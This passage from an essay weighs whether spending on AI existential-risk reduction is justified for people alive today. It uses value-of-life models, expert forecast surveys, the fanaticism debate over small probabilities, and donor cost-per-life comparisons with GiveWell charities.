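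The corrected model undermines the claim that spending 1% of GDP is easy to justify at a 1% risk, but it provides little evidence about whether the first few billion dollars would be well spent. In Jones's model, the first billion dollars achieves hardly any more than the hundredth billion. A $10 billion program would lower the risk by roughly 1 in 900,000, far less than the 1 in 65,000 that Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures require. The model's estimate seems too low for such a neglected field.

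### Would people really pay this much?

Jones supports his figures by comparing AI risk to COVID-19. The United States lost about 4% of GDP to lockdowns and other precautions against a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%, and he notes that many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. He doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount. Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, objects that COVID deaths were visible and the costs of fighting the disease were well defined, but that neither is true of AI.

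Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, looks at asteroids instead, since a large one could also kill everyone. She estimates that about $3 billion of American spending lowered the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. That implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of what Jones's model suggests. At that value, spending 1% of GDP on AI safety would have to lower each person's risk of death by 1.1 percentage points to be worthwhile, which is impossible if the risk is only 1%.

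People may care more about extinction than low spending on asteroid defense suggests. In a 2023 Pew survey that Chevalier cites, 60% of American adults said asteroid defense should be a top priority for NASA, and only 9% said NASA shouldn't do it. She suggests that spending may be low because people have trouble judging very small risks and countries leave the expense to others. Both problems are likely to be worse for AI. Her calculation is better evidence of what governments will do than of what their citizens would want if they understood the odds.

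### Recent estimates of the risk

The most useful new forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly questions AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the panel answered questions between May 19 and June 10, 2026. One was about the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people died within five years. The median expert gave these answers for two possible levels of AI progress:

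| AI in 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A capable assistant to human workers (slow progress) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Able to match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks (rapid progress) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A catastrophe of this kind could fall far short of extinction. A 1% chance of it would add about 0.1 percentage points to an average person's risk of death if it killed just over 10% of people, and 1 point if it killed everyone. With rapid progress, the 1%-of-GDP program would therefore have to remove between 8.5% and 85% of the risk before 2030, or between 1.7% and 17% of the risk before 2050, depending on how many people the catastrophe killed. With slow progress, the entire risk before 2030 is smaller than the required cut. A ten-year program starting now would run until about 2036, so the relevant risk lies between the 2030 and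 2050 figures.

Combining the two rows into a single forecast requires a probability of rapid progress. In an earlier LEAP result, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that the world most closely resembled the rapid scenario. That figure is a forecast of the panel's answers, not a probability of rapid progress. The institute first reported it as an ordinary probability and changed the wording after critics complained.

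Many people still cite older surveys. Hadshar describes a 2022 tournament in which 89 experts and 80 superforecasters exchanged arguments for several months. The experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.38%. In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, of whom 1,321 gave a probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The question included outcomes in which everyone lives and set no deadline, so we can't use the 5% directly in a ten-year test. AI Impacts also ran a 2024 round but had not published the results as of October 2025, according to its *FAQ*.

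Survey estimates depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people who came to a talk at Harvard, using a slightly altered version of the 2023 question. Before the talk, their mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean, and their median answer was in the 40% to 60% range. People who attend a talk on AI extinction risk are unlikely to be typical, and AI had also advanced a lot in the two years between the surveys.

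Famous individuals disagree even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the chance of "doom" from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks (10% to 20%), the researcher Paul Christiano (46%), and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (99.9%). Many of the people listed don't say what period they mean, and "doom" can mean extinction or a permanent loss of control. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts know little about the main ideas in AI safety. They could be underestimating the danger because they haven't heard the arguments, or people who already find the danger plausible could be more likely to study it.

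*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see how the rest of the group answered, and can then revise their views. The experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. A million deaths, or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, was enough to count as catastrophic, so the experts could be right about all 18 risks even if the chance of extinction were close to zero.

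Surveys also have problems that more respondents won't solve. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists question wording, participant selection, and anchoring (the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees). LEAP questions the same people repeatedly, which makes it easier to tell real changes of mind from noise. But it can't show whether their extinction estimates are accurate, because there is no past record to check them against and nobody would be left to score the forecasts if extinction happened.

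A reasonable range for each person's risk of dying from AI over the next decade might be about 0.1% to a few percent. At 0.1%, spending 1% of GDP is almost impossible to justify by counting only people now alive. At 3%, it is worthwhile if it removes about one thirty-fifth of the risk. The case for a one-off $10 billion program depends much less on where the risk falls in this range. Even if the risk is only 0.1%, the program would be worthwhile if it removed 0.3% of that risk, valuing each life at $10 million without discounting.

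### What money has achieved so far

Very little money goes to AI safety compared with these sums. The software engineer Stephen McAleese estimates in DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a New York Times article from November 2025, that the world spent a little over $100 million on reducing existential risk from AI in 2024. One percent of annual US GDP is roughly $300 billion, about 3,000 times as much. Lashkari puts American spending on climate mitigation and prevention at 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP, so a rich country can spend 1% of its income on a global danger.

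McAleese worked from grant databases, which would miss most of what AI companies spend on their own safety researchers and computing power. That spending could be large. In 2023, OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to keeping superintelligent AI under control. If companies already spend billions, a government grant would add to a larger effort and might achieve less than we would expect from the $100 million figure.

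Nobody has measured how much extinction risk any of this money removed. The Delphi experts thought that practical measures and sensible regulation could reduce the worst risks, but that several would still have at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophe. Their answers are encouraging about reducing serious harm from AI in general, but they are weak evidence about extinction, which might require very different safeguards.

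In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) models how more safety research could reduce the risk from AI. A hypothetical AI company uses 50% of its computing power to develop stronger models, 45% to serve customers and 5% for safety research. It takes 18 months to go from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms the best experts. The risk of permanently losing control of AI rises as models become more capable, while safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later stage less dangerous. Gan then shifts computing power from customers to safety, especially early on, so customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received over the period. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% under a lower starting assumption.

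These reductions, of about a third and more than two-fifths, are large. If real safety research worked half as well, a company that made its customers wait longer or use weaker models could remove more of the risk than the 1%-of-GDP program needs to remove when the risk is 1%. But Gan had to assume that safety research reduces the danger, and he describes the numbers as a conditional scenario, not an estimate. The more useful lesson is that early research is worth more than late research, because the knowledge protects people through every later stage.

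Chevalier's asteroid example shows what better evidence would look like. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a harmless asteroid and changed its path. Engineers can now measure how well deflection works and improve it. AI researchers can test whether a method makes today's models behave better, but they can't yet run a comparable test on a system able to kill everyone.

Lashkari also points out that Jones treats safety spending as separate from AI development, even though most proposals for making AI safer affect how companies develop it or how fast. If the most effective measure is slower development, most of its cost won't appear in a safety budget.

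The present-people case is therefore much stronger for a first $10 billion than for 1% of GDP every year. To reach $300 billion a year, spending would have to grow about 3,000-fold from McAleese's estimate, and there is no good reason to expect the last of those dollars to reduce the risk as much as the first. A government could start with a few billion dollars a year and expand the program if researchers made progress, although this would be risky if advanced AI were only a few years away.

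### Why nearer dates matter

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) lists predicted dates, ranging from 2027 to 2047, for AI that can do all economically valuable work better than people. The median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus in April 2026 was 2032. In surveys, AI researchers' predictions have moved earlier over the past decade. Timing matters a lot to the present-people case because the later a catastrophe happens, the more of its victims will be people who aren't alive today.

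The share changes quickly. For example, suppose everyone lives to exactly 80 and the population is steady, with equal numbers at every age. If extinction came in 20 years, a quarter of the victims would be under 20 and so not alive today. The others would be older and have fewer years left to lose.

| Years until extinction | Share of victims who are alive today | Their share of the years of life lost |
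|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94% | 88% |
| 10 | 88% | 77% |
| 20 | 75% | 56% |
| 40 | 50% | 25% |
| 60 | 25% | 6% |

People alive now would bear nearly all of the loss in years of life from a catastrophe in 2032, but only a small part of the loss from one in the 2080s, even though just as many people would die. Someone who gives future people equal weight would think the two catastrophes about equally bad for their victims.

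The same effect appears in Jones's model. A 40-year-old with 40 years left would lose 35 of them if everyone died in five years, but only 20 if everyone died in 20 years. After discounting, the same cut in risk is worth about twice as much to that person if the danger is five years away rather than 20. But a nearer danger also leaves less time to reduce the risk. In LEAP, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress was more dangerous because governments and society would have less time to adapt. If research needs ten years to produce results, funding it is less useful against a catastrophe in five years, even though people alive today would lose more years of life than in a later one.

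The LEAP forecasts give a rough idea of how much of this century's risk falls on people alive today. With rapid progress, the median expert's answers imply one percentage point of risk by 2030, four more by 2050 and five more by 2100. If each period's risk falls at its midpoint and the catastrophe kills everyone, people now alive bear about 44% of the expected loss of life in the simple population above. With slow progress, the century's risk is one-fifth as large, but their share is almost the same, at about 43%.

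## Is it fanatical to act when one person's contribution barely changes the odds?

Even if the chance that AI kills everyone is several percent, no single researcher or donor is likely to change it by much. Suppose 10,000 people work on AI safety and together cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. On average, each of them cuts it by one ten-thousandth of a point, or one in a million. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so each of them saves about 8,000 present lives in expectation. Yet each can be almost certain that their own work will make no difference to whether humanity survives.

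Some people conclude that anyone who acts on such small odds has fallen for Pascal's mugging. In *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, Gregory Lewis (2022) says he sometimes hears this from people who merely think the risk itself is low, at one in 1,000 or one in 10,000. He replies that a risk 100 times smaller makes the work 100 times less valuable, other things equal, but doesn't make it a mugging.

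### One-in-a-million risks in everyday life

Lewis proposes one in a million as a cautious threshold, because people routinely act on risks of that size. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Pilots still rehearse engine failures in simulators and plan for one in a briefing before each takeoff. Nobody thinks they have been fooled by a bad philosophical argument, even though a pilot who skipped the briefing would almost certainly land safely.

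Voting involves longer odds. Lewis cites a rough formula that puts the chance of casting the deciding vote among n voters between 1/n and 10/n, depending on how close the race is. With 50 million voters, the chance might be one in 10 million. If the better party would make each of 70 million citizens $500 better off, a vote for it is worth $3,500 to the country in expectation. Someone who ignores chances of one in a million or less can't use this argument for voting.

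Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, makes a similar comparison with seat belts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. He thinks it is hard to find a view that undermines the usual longtermist projects without also undermining them. But he calls it naive to say that preventing extinction should come first even at odds of one in a quadrillion, and equally naive to dismiss longtermists as victims of Pascal's mugging.

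Seat belts are the weakest of these examples. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* points out that wearing one requires almost no sacrifice, while a fanatic would give up any amount for a tiny chance of a big enough prize. Pilot training and asteroid surveys are better comparisons because they cost real money. NASA's survey of large asteroids had cost $71 million by 2012, and by Lewis's figures the chance of a planet-killing impact is between one in a million and one in 10 million a century. Lewis accepts that such spending might be excessive. If it is, someone has made an ordinary arithmetic mistake, because the benefits multiplied by their probabilities don't cover the cost.

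### Dividing up a joint effort

The implications of ignoring small chances also depend on whether people consider their choices one at a time or together. Lewis estimates that crossing a road once without looking carries about an eight-in-a-million risk of serious injury. A pedestrian who ignored chances below one in 100,000 would therefore not bother looking. Doing this once a day for 80 years would carry about a one-in-five chance of serious injury.

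The same thing happens with the 10,000 safety workers. Under the rule, their combined work is worth doing, but each worker reduces the risk by only one in a million and so should find another job. If they all do, the risk stays one percentage point higher, an expected loss of 82 million present lives.

Lewis therefore loosens his threshold. Acting on a small chance doesn't count as Pascal's mugging if the chance reaches one in a million on at least one reasonable way of dividing things up. The mugger's offer still fails this test. As Kosonen (2022) notes in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, however many people pay him, the chance that any of them gets the reward hardly rises, because either he has magical powers or he doesn't. The safety workers' contributions, by assumption, do add up.

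### Kosonen's three arguments

Kosonen asks whether treating small probabilities as zero would defeat longtermism, and considers three arguments that it would.

The low risks argument is that existential catastrophes are too unlikely to bother with. This is hard to maintain for AI. Ord estimates the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at one in 10 this century. Even the very cautious figure of one in 1,000 that Kosonen borrows from Greaves and MacAskill is ten times Buffon's threshold for ignoring a risk, which is one in 10,000. Monton's threshold is far lower, about one in two quadrillion.

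Kosonen adds that tail discounting, which ignores only the very best and very worst outcomes, would count extinction even if it were very unlikely, because some plausible futures are better than extinction and others are worse. She admits that a critic could see this as a defect, since discounting small probabilities was supposed to exclude very unlikely outcomes.

According to the small future argument, too few future people remain once we ignore unlikely possibilities such as space settlement and digital minds. Kosonen tests this with a donor whose $10,000 could save 2.5 lives through malaria nets. She assumes a steady population of 11 billion, 80-year lifespans, and a far future that begins in 100 years.

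| Use of $10,000 | Cut in extinction risk | Far-future people needed to match the nets | How long humanity must be expected to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 in 10 billion | 25 billion | 265 years |
| Pandemic prevention | 1 in 50 trillion | 125 trillion | 900,000 years |
| Asteroid detection | 1 in 33,000 trillion | 83,000 trillion | 600 million years |

An expected 265 years corresponds to an extinction risk of about 0.38% a year, or 31% a century. Nearly all of those years fall within the next 2,000, so a donor can ignore galaxies and digital minds and still prefer AI safety. But the margin is modest. If the risk is one in six every century, the AI safety donation adds about six far-future lives in expectation, compared with 2.5 from the nets. If that donation is only a third as effective as Kosonen assumes, the nets add more.

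In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen calls the no difference argument the strongest of the three. The argument distinguishes worlds where AI destroys humanity whatever the donor does, worlds where humanity is safe whatever the donor does, and worlds where the donation determines which happens. The last group has a probability of one in 10 billion. If the donor ignores that group, the gift to AI safety achieves nothing, while the malaria nets save lives in every world.

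One of Kosonen's replies is that rules of this kind give incoherent advice. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 5%, and a donor ignores any difference smaller than two percentage points (an absurdly high threshold that keeps the numbers simple). The donor has three options:

- Malaria nets save two lives and leave the risk at 5%.
- A pure safety program lowers the risk to 3%.
- A mixed program lowers it to 4% and saves one life.

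The pure program beats the nets because two points are enough to count. The nets beat the mixed program because one point doesn't count and two lives are better than one. The mixed program beats the pure one because the one-point difference again doesn't count and one life is better than none. So the donor's preferences are circular. Comparing each option with doing nothing avoids this, but Kosonen shows that this method can rank one space program above another that does at least as well whatever happens.

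Kosonen's more general reply is about joint action. Suppose an asteroid is heading for Earth and a million defense batteries each have a one-in-200,000 chance of hitting it. If they all fire, the chance that at least one hits is over 99%. If every crew ignores chances below one in 100,000 and wants to save the small cost of firing, nobody fires and everyone dies. To avoid this, the crews have to consider what they can achieve together. But donors to AI safety could reason the same way, and together they have a substantial chance of making a difference. Kosonen concludes that the no difference argument fails if this kind of group reasoning is sound, and that discounting small probabilities is implausible if it isn't.

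The second half of that conclusion is weaker than the first. A rule can be right for each person even though everyone would do better if they all followed a different one. Kosonen also grants in the interview that for many people the chance of making a difference may fall below a reasonable threshold. Her argument challenges anyone who wants to discount such small chances, but it doesn't show that an individual donor who does so is making a mistake.

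### Unlikely or outlandish?

Probability may be the wrong test of whether an act is fanatical. In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek compares two offers and stipulates that they have the same expected value. In one, a shifty stranger asks for your pocket change and promises to use magic to save a quadrillion people in another dimension. In the other, a warlord is withholding medicine that would save millions of children, and promises to release it if you give him your pocket change and it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Kaczmarek would refuse the stranger and pay the warlord, and he expects many people to agree.

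A threshold can't explain this, because both chances are tiny. Kaczmarek argues that snow in Los Angeles would be rare but consistent with our understanding of the world, while the stranger's magic would force us to abandon that understanding. He proposes that people may ignore an outcome if it could happen only if a theory they scarcely believe were true. They don't have to ignore it, so someone who pays the stranger isn't irrational.

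By this standard, a gift to AI safety looks much more like the warlord's offer. It works through ordinary steps, such as a grant paying for research that helps a company notice a dangerous flaw. Whether the catastrophe is outlandish depends on what a person believes about AI. Experts who give it a few percent chance can't dismiss it as outlandish, but someone who thinks machines will never be capable of causing it perhaps can. So Kaczmarek's test doesn't settle the disagreement about AI, but it shows that the two sides need to argue about how AI works rather than how small a probability is worth acting on.

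### A billion dollars for a one-in-100,000 chance

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe this century by at least one in 100,000. They assume that the risk is 0.1% and that the money would remove 1% of that risk. Thornley, summarizing their paper, uses this as an example of a choice that might seem fanatical, since the same billion could help many people almost for certain. Greaves and MacAskill reply that people sensibly wear a seat belt to reduce the one-in-a-million risk of dying on a 500-mile drive, and one in 100,000 is ten times as large.

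The example looks even less fanatical at the prices governments use. In Shulman and Thornley's cautious calculation, a cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion to Americans. A cut of one in 100,000 is a hundredth as large, so it is worth about $6.5 billion, or 6.5 times the cost. (Neither paper makes this comparison, but it follows from their figures.) The cost works out to $3 per American and the benefit to about $20. If only Americans now alive count, the benefit is still about $5.2 billion.

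These figures depend on when the catastrophe would happen. Shulman and Thornley consider the next ten years, while Greaves and MacAskill consider the next hundred. At a 7% discount rate, the $6.5 billion falls below the $1 billion cost if the catastrophe would otherwise happen more than about 37 years from now. Greaves and MacAskill also define catastrophe more broadly, to include futures in which AI takes control and suppresses people without killing them, and the value of a statistical life doesn't measure that loss.

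Greaves and MacAskill also say there is no hard quantitative evidence of what AI safety spending achieves. If the risk and the share of it that the money removes are each only 40% of what they suppose, the program barely breaks even. That is a good reason to argue about the estimates, but it doesn't make the program fanatical. A government that funds it on these grounds is paying what it would pay for the same amount of safety from highway guardrails.

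*Some thoughts on fanaticism*, which defends discounting small probabilities, also considers one in 100,000 implausibly high for a threshold. It argues that discounting conflicts with maximizing expected value when donors consider less promising projects. If a life costs $4,000 to save and the future holds 10²⁴ people, expected value favors any $4,000 grant that cuts extinction risk by more than one in 10²⁴ over saving a life. Once donors who maximize expected value had fully funded the best organizations, they would have to support an independent researcher with a one-in-10²⁰ chance of helping before they bought another malaria net. Donors who discount small probabilities can fund the good organizations without also funding the researcher.

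### When the average misleads

The calculation for the 10,000 workers gives an average, and a particular person's chance of making a difference may be far lower. A vote in a close race might have a one-in-10-million chance of deciding it, but a vote in a safe district has almost none. AI safety could be like a safe district if the problem is so easy that companies will solve it anyway, or so hard that nobody can. A donor who thinks there is a 90% chance that one of these is true should lower their estimate accordingly, after checking that the average doesn't already account for this possibility.

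If the effect is proportional to that of the $1 billion, a $10,000 gift cuts the risk by one in 10 billion. Greaves and MacAskill concede that the case is less clear for individuals than for society. They found hardly any everyday decisions that people base on such small odds. The closest is wearing a seat belt for a one-mile drive, which lowers the risk of death by about one in a billion, and they doubt that people do it for that reason. They think a small gift has at least a proportional effect, because the best projects usually get funded first and later money achieves less. That could be wrong if a project needs a large sum before it achieves anything.

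Some commenters on Lewis's post think the real problem is that we know so little about these chances. Airlines can estimate risks from millions of flights, but someone estimating what a year of AI safety research would achieve may have to multiply five guesses, each of which could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Even if the errors are independent and partly cancel, the answer could easily be wrong by a factor of more than 100. Another commenter suggests that even a one-in-a-trillion chance should be taken at face value if good astronomy supports it, but not if someone has more or less made it up. Lewis agrees that this matters but would lower the estimate, perhaps by several factors of ten, and then treat it like any other. That seems right, although the donor still has to guess how much to lower it.

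A contribution could also make things worse. Another commenter points out that early safety research might speed up AI or send a young field in the wrong direction. His rule is to ignore a long shot when the same reasoning supports the opposite action equally well. His example assumed a one-in-a-trillion chance of human-level AI within 200 years, which few people would defend now. Greaves and MacAskill think it is too pessimistic to say that AI safety work is as likely to backfire as to succeed.

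Still, the possibility of causing extinction can shrink the expected benefit a lot. If a career has a three-in-10-million chance of preventing extinction and a two-in-10-million chance of causing it, the net reduction in risk is one in 10 million, a third of what it would be without the chance of harm. If the career is more likely to cause extinction than to prevent it, the same enormous stakes become a reason to quit. For some kinds of work nobody knows which is more likely, and then multiplying by eight billion lives, or 10²⁴, doesn't help determine whether the work is worth doing.

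### Who belongs to the group?

One problem with group reasoning is that a donor to AI safety doesn't control the other donors. This differs from wearing a seat belt, because a driver can choose to wear one on every trip and so reduce their lifetime risk of dying in a car crash, which is about one in 100. One commenter on a summary of Kosonen's paper asks why someone who cares only about people's welfare should consider what a whole group could achieve, when "everyone donates" isn't one of their options.

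Kosonen mentions several possible answers. Groups may have reasons to act that give their members reasons too, or a person may help cause a result even when their contribution isn't decisive. Rule-consequentialists would follow the rule whose general acceptance has the best results. Under evidential decision theory, an act's value depends partly on what it indicates about the world, so your donation counts as a sign that people like you will donate too. This works only if other donors think enough like you. All of these theories are disputed, so a donor who relies on one of them takes on another premise.

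We also have to decide who is in the group. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* tentatively suggests everyone who takes the same action. A commenter asks whether it should include the people creating the danger, who could perhaps remove it by stopping. The wider the group, the less a threshold rules out. If the group includes everyone who ever faces a small chance of doing good, their combined chance nearly always exceeds the threshold, and discounting is effectively the same as maximizing expected value. If the group is narrow, two groups can each ignore a danger that they could have prevented together.

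But only people who discount small chances need to appeal to the group's combined effect. Someone who maximizes expected value can multiply a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of extinction by 8.2 billion lives and get about 8,000 expected lives saved, as long as one in a million is a fair estimate of what their own work contributes. If they count only people now alive, a reduction smaller than one in 8.2 billion is worth less than saving one life for certain.

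## Would a donor who counts only present people put AI risk first?

Donors can save lives far more cheaply than governments do. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, according to Jones, so they would consider a safety program that costs $5 million per life well worth the money. GiveWell researches which programs save the most lives per dollar. According to its *Our Top Charities*, its grants from 2022 to 2024 saved a life for an average of $3,500 with vitamin A supplements, $4,000 with malaria medicine, $4,500 with cash for parents who bring their babies to be vaccinated, and $5,500 with bed nets.

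The donor's price of $5,000 a life is 2,000 times lower than the government's $10 million, but the donor counts everyone alive, about 25 times as many people as there are Americans. Without discounting, a $10 billion program breaks even for the US government if it cuts the risk of extinction by 1 in 330,000. To match the charities, it has to cut the risk by 1 in 4,100, which is 80 times as much.

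In Greaves and MacAskill's example, $1 billion cuts the risk of an AI catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the money saves 82,000 present lives in expectation, at about $12,200 each. That passes the government's test, but it fails the donor's because the same money spent on bed nets would save about 180,000 lives.

### Lifland's comparison

Eli Lifland compared the options in 2022, using rough public estimates and counting only people then alive.

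| Use of the money | Cost per life saved, or the equivalent |
|---|---|
| Reducing existential risk in general | $125 to $1,250 |
| Reducing AI risk | $375 |
| Animal welfare | $450 |
| Reducing biological risk | $1,000 |
| Preventing nuclear war | $1,250 |
| Global health charities | $4,500 |

For AI, he started with an estimate by the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours that another $100 million a year would reduce the risk by 1%. He supposed that the spending would last 30 years, for a total of $3 billion, and he borrowed Ord's figure of 10% for the risk itself. With 8 billion people alive, that gives

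$3 billion ÷ (8 billion × 10% × 1%) = $375 per life.

Everything here except the population is a guess. Lifland wasn't sure whether 80,000 Hours meant 1% of the risk or one percentage point. He chose the first, but the second would lower the cost to $37.50. Ord's 10% covers existential catastrophes, some of which would leave people alive. The 30 years were Lifland's assumption.

Some of the other rows are even less reliable. For biological risk, the published estimate that Lifland used works out to about $104,000 per life. He thought this was too conservative, partly because the same work would prevent smaller pandemics, so he divided it by 100. The top row is a target from a proposed fund, not an estimate. The fund would aim to cut existential risk by 0.01 percentage points for every $100 million to $1 billion it spent. As a commenter pointed out, setting a target doesn't mean that any project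 meets it. Some of the projects behind the target, such as refuges, would help civilization recover from a disaster without saving most of the people alive when it struck.

The table puts AI 12 times ahead of global health and slightly ahead of animal welfare. But Lifland thought many of the estimates could be wrong by a factor of 10 or even 100, so he called the options roughly equal and concluded that strongly prioritizing existential risk may require caring about future people.

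The animal welfare figure depends almost entirely on how much a chicken's suffering counts compared with a person's. Lifland used an estimate that animal charities do about ten times as much good per dollar as global health charities. One commenter, who gave a chicken twice the moral weight of a human, had calculated that campaigns for better chicken farming do 10,000 times as much good, which would lower the figure to 45 cents.

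But a donor who counts only beings alive today has little reason to fund these campaigns. Chickens raised for meat live about 40 days and laying hens up to two years, and farms usually introduce reforms with the next flock, so hardly any animal alive at the time of the donation benefits. A donor who does count future chickens would also have to consider that human extinction would end factory farming, which might make preventing extinction look much worse if farmed animals' lives are as bad as these donors think.

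Alexander replied that calculations like Lifland's don't describe how people choose. A normal person choosing between preventing the death of everyone they love and giving chickens bigger cages wouldn't decide by cost-effectiveness. He noted that the effective altruism movement didn't either, since it spent more on global health than on animal welfare and AI risk combined. In his view, a perfect philosopher would first have to settle a dozen other awkward questions, including how to weigh farmed animals against people. Alexander said his own longtermism was based on a sense that extinction would be "extra bad", even compared with many billions of deaths.

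He is probably right about most people. But a foundation with $1 billion to give away has to compare its options, and a donor who thinks extinction is worse than the deaths it involves is counting more than harm to present people. Lifland answered that anyone who asks people to devote their careers to a cause should be honest about which premises the request depends on.

The two also disagreed about how much money can reduce existential risk. In *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, Alexander calculated that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth 7,000 lives, which would cost $30 million to save through GiveWell's charities. He thought $30 million spent on existential risk could probably do much better. Lifland didn't find this obvious. At $30 million per one-in-a-million reduction, reducing the risk by 0.01 percentage points would cost $3 billion. That is only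 three times the upper end of the funding target, a gap well within the estimates' uncertainty.

### Returns fall as spending grows

In 2021, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours calculated that spending $234 billion to lower existential risk by one percentage point would save lives as cheaply as GiveWell's best charities, even with no weight on future generations. That is 78 million lives at $3,000 each. With today's population and GiveWell's current cost per life saved, the break-even amount is between $290 billion and $450 billion.

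Todd thought the first percentage point of risk reduction might cost only $10 billion, or about $130 per life. The next might cost $100 billion or more, or at least $1,300 per life. He expected the world to spend at least tens of billions on existential risk over the next few decades, and guessed that donations at that stage would achieve 10 to 100 times less than the first billion. Raising Lifland's $375 by the same factor would give $3,750 to $37,500. Todd concluded that someone who cares only about the near term could easily prefer malaria nets. He thought making existential risk the top priority probably requires valuing future generations at 10 to 100 times as much as the present one, which is still far less weight than strong longtermism gives them.

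Lifland was less sure that the first billion would be so productive. AI safety was a young field without settled methods, so there might be no easy gains, and some of the early work might have done harm.

A simple formula makes it possible to say when the ranking would change. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* (2026) assumes that each doubling of all the research done so far removes 5% of the remaining risk. If research costs the same throughout, the price of saving one more life is

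S ÷ (0.074 × R × N),

where S is the total spent so far, R is the remaining risk and N is the number of people alive. (The 0.074 converts 5% per doubling into a rate for the next dollar.) With $1 billion already spent and a 1% risk, the next life costs about $165. The price doubles whenever total spending doubles, and it reaches the $3,500 of vitamin A supplements at $21 billion. If the risk is only 0.1%, it gets there at $2.1 billion. AI companies may have spent that much already on their own safety research, in which case a donor who believes the lower figure should choose the supplements now.

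The 5% figure comes from a suggestion in an online comment, and nobody has measured it. A donor who thinks 0.5% is closer to the truth would divide both of these limits by ten.

Global health has diminishing returns too. GiveWell (2021) expects its programs to become less cost-effective over time, and quickly if its funding grows fast, because it funds the best opportunities first. The cost of saving a life already varies a lot within one program. GiveWell estimated that two malaria medicine grants it made in March 2024 would save a life for about $3,500 in Borno, Nigeria, and $6,500 in Togo.

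There is still plenty to fund, however. GiveWell directed $427 million to charities in 2025 and expected the programs to save about 86,000 lives (*Metrics Report 2025*, 2026), or about $5,000 per life, even counting money that went to programs with other aims. It expects its grants to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026. A very large donor might push up the cost per life, but an ordinary donor can treat it as fixed.

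### The stake of present people shrinks

Lifland counts 8 billion present lives as lost no matter when the catastrophe happens. A commenter objected that this overstates the loss, because people now alive have less to lose from a later catastrophe.

In the simple population used earlier, everyone lives to 80. If the danger is spread evenly over the next 80 years, extinction would take from people alive today, on average, a third as many years of life as it would if everyone died now. Lifland's cost per life therefore triples, to about $1,100.

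The charities also save mostly small children, who have more years left than the average person. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* assumes that a saved child gains 58 years. On that assumption, a charity that saves a life for $4,500 buys a year of life for $78. Lifland's AI spending buys a year for about $9 if the catastrophe would otherwise happen immediately, $12 if in ten years, and $28 if the danger is spread over 80 years. In the last case, AI's advantage shrinks from 12 times to less than three, so the donor's case for AI depends heavily on the danger being close.

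*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* applies a similar correction in its most pessimistic case. It counts only the 8.3 billion people now alive and assumes that each has 40 more years to live and that extinction is 30 years away, so extinction would cut each life short by ten years. It also assumes that 10,000 researchers working for 20 years have a 1% chance of lowering the risk by one percentage point. On these assumptions, each researcher saves about 40 years of life, or one life, per year of work. That is slightly worse than donating £3,000 a year, which saves 1.2 lives by the post's figures. A donor who pays a researcher $100,000 a year would spend $100,000 per life saved, about 20 times GiveWell's estimated cost.

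(The assumption that everyone has exactly 40 years left makes the correction too large. In a population of mixed ages, people would keep about 39% of their stake after 30 years instead of 25%.)

*The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (Lewis, 2018) predates all of these and is the most careful attempt to value existential risk reduction without counting future people. Lewis assumed that 7.6 billion people had an average of 32.5 years left to live, or 247 billion years in total. He also assumed a 1% risk of extinction from all causes over the century, spread evenly, and a project that costs $1 billion a year and removes 1% of the risk. He modeled a single year because, if only present people count, the same spending would be worth less ten years later. The project saved about 330,000 years of life in expectation, and the average cost was $9,200 per year of life, within a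 range of $1,500 to $26,000.

Dividing $1 billion by 330,000 gives only $3,000 per year of life. Lewis's figure is probably higher because he averaged the cost over uncertain inputs, and the cases in which the money achieves little pull that average up. A donor who wants the most expected years of life per dollar should use the lower figure, which is still more than 30 times what GiveWell's charities spend to add a year of life. Lewis concluded that reducing existential risk is a good buy, better than extra health spending in rich countries, but unlikely to be the best one, and that "we should be suspicious if it were".

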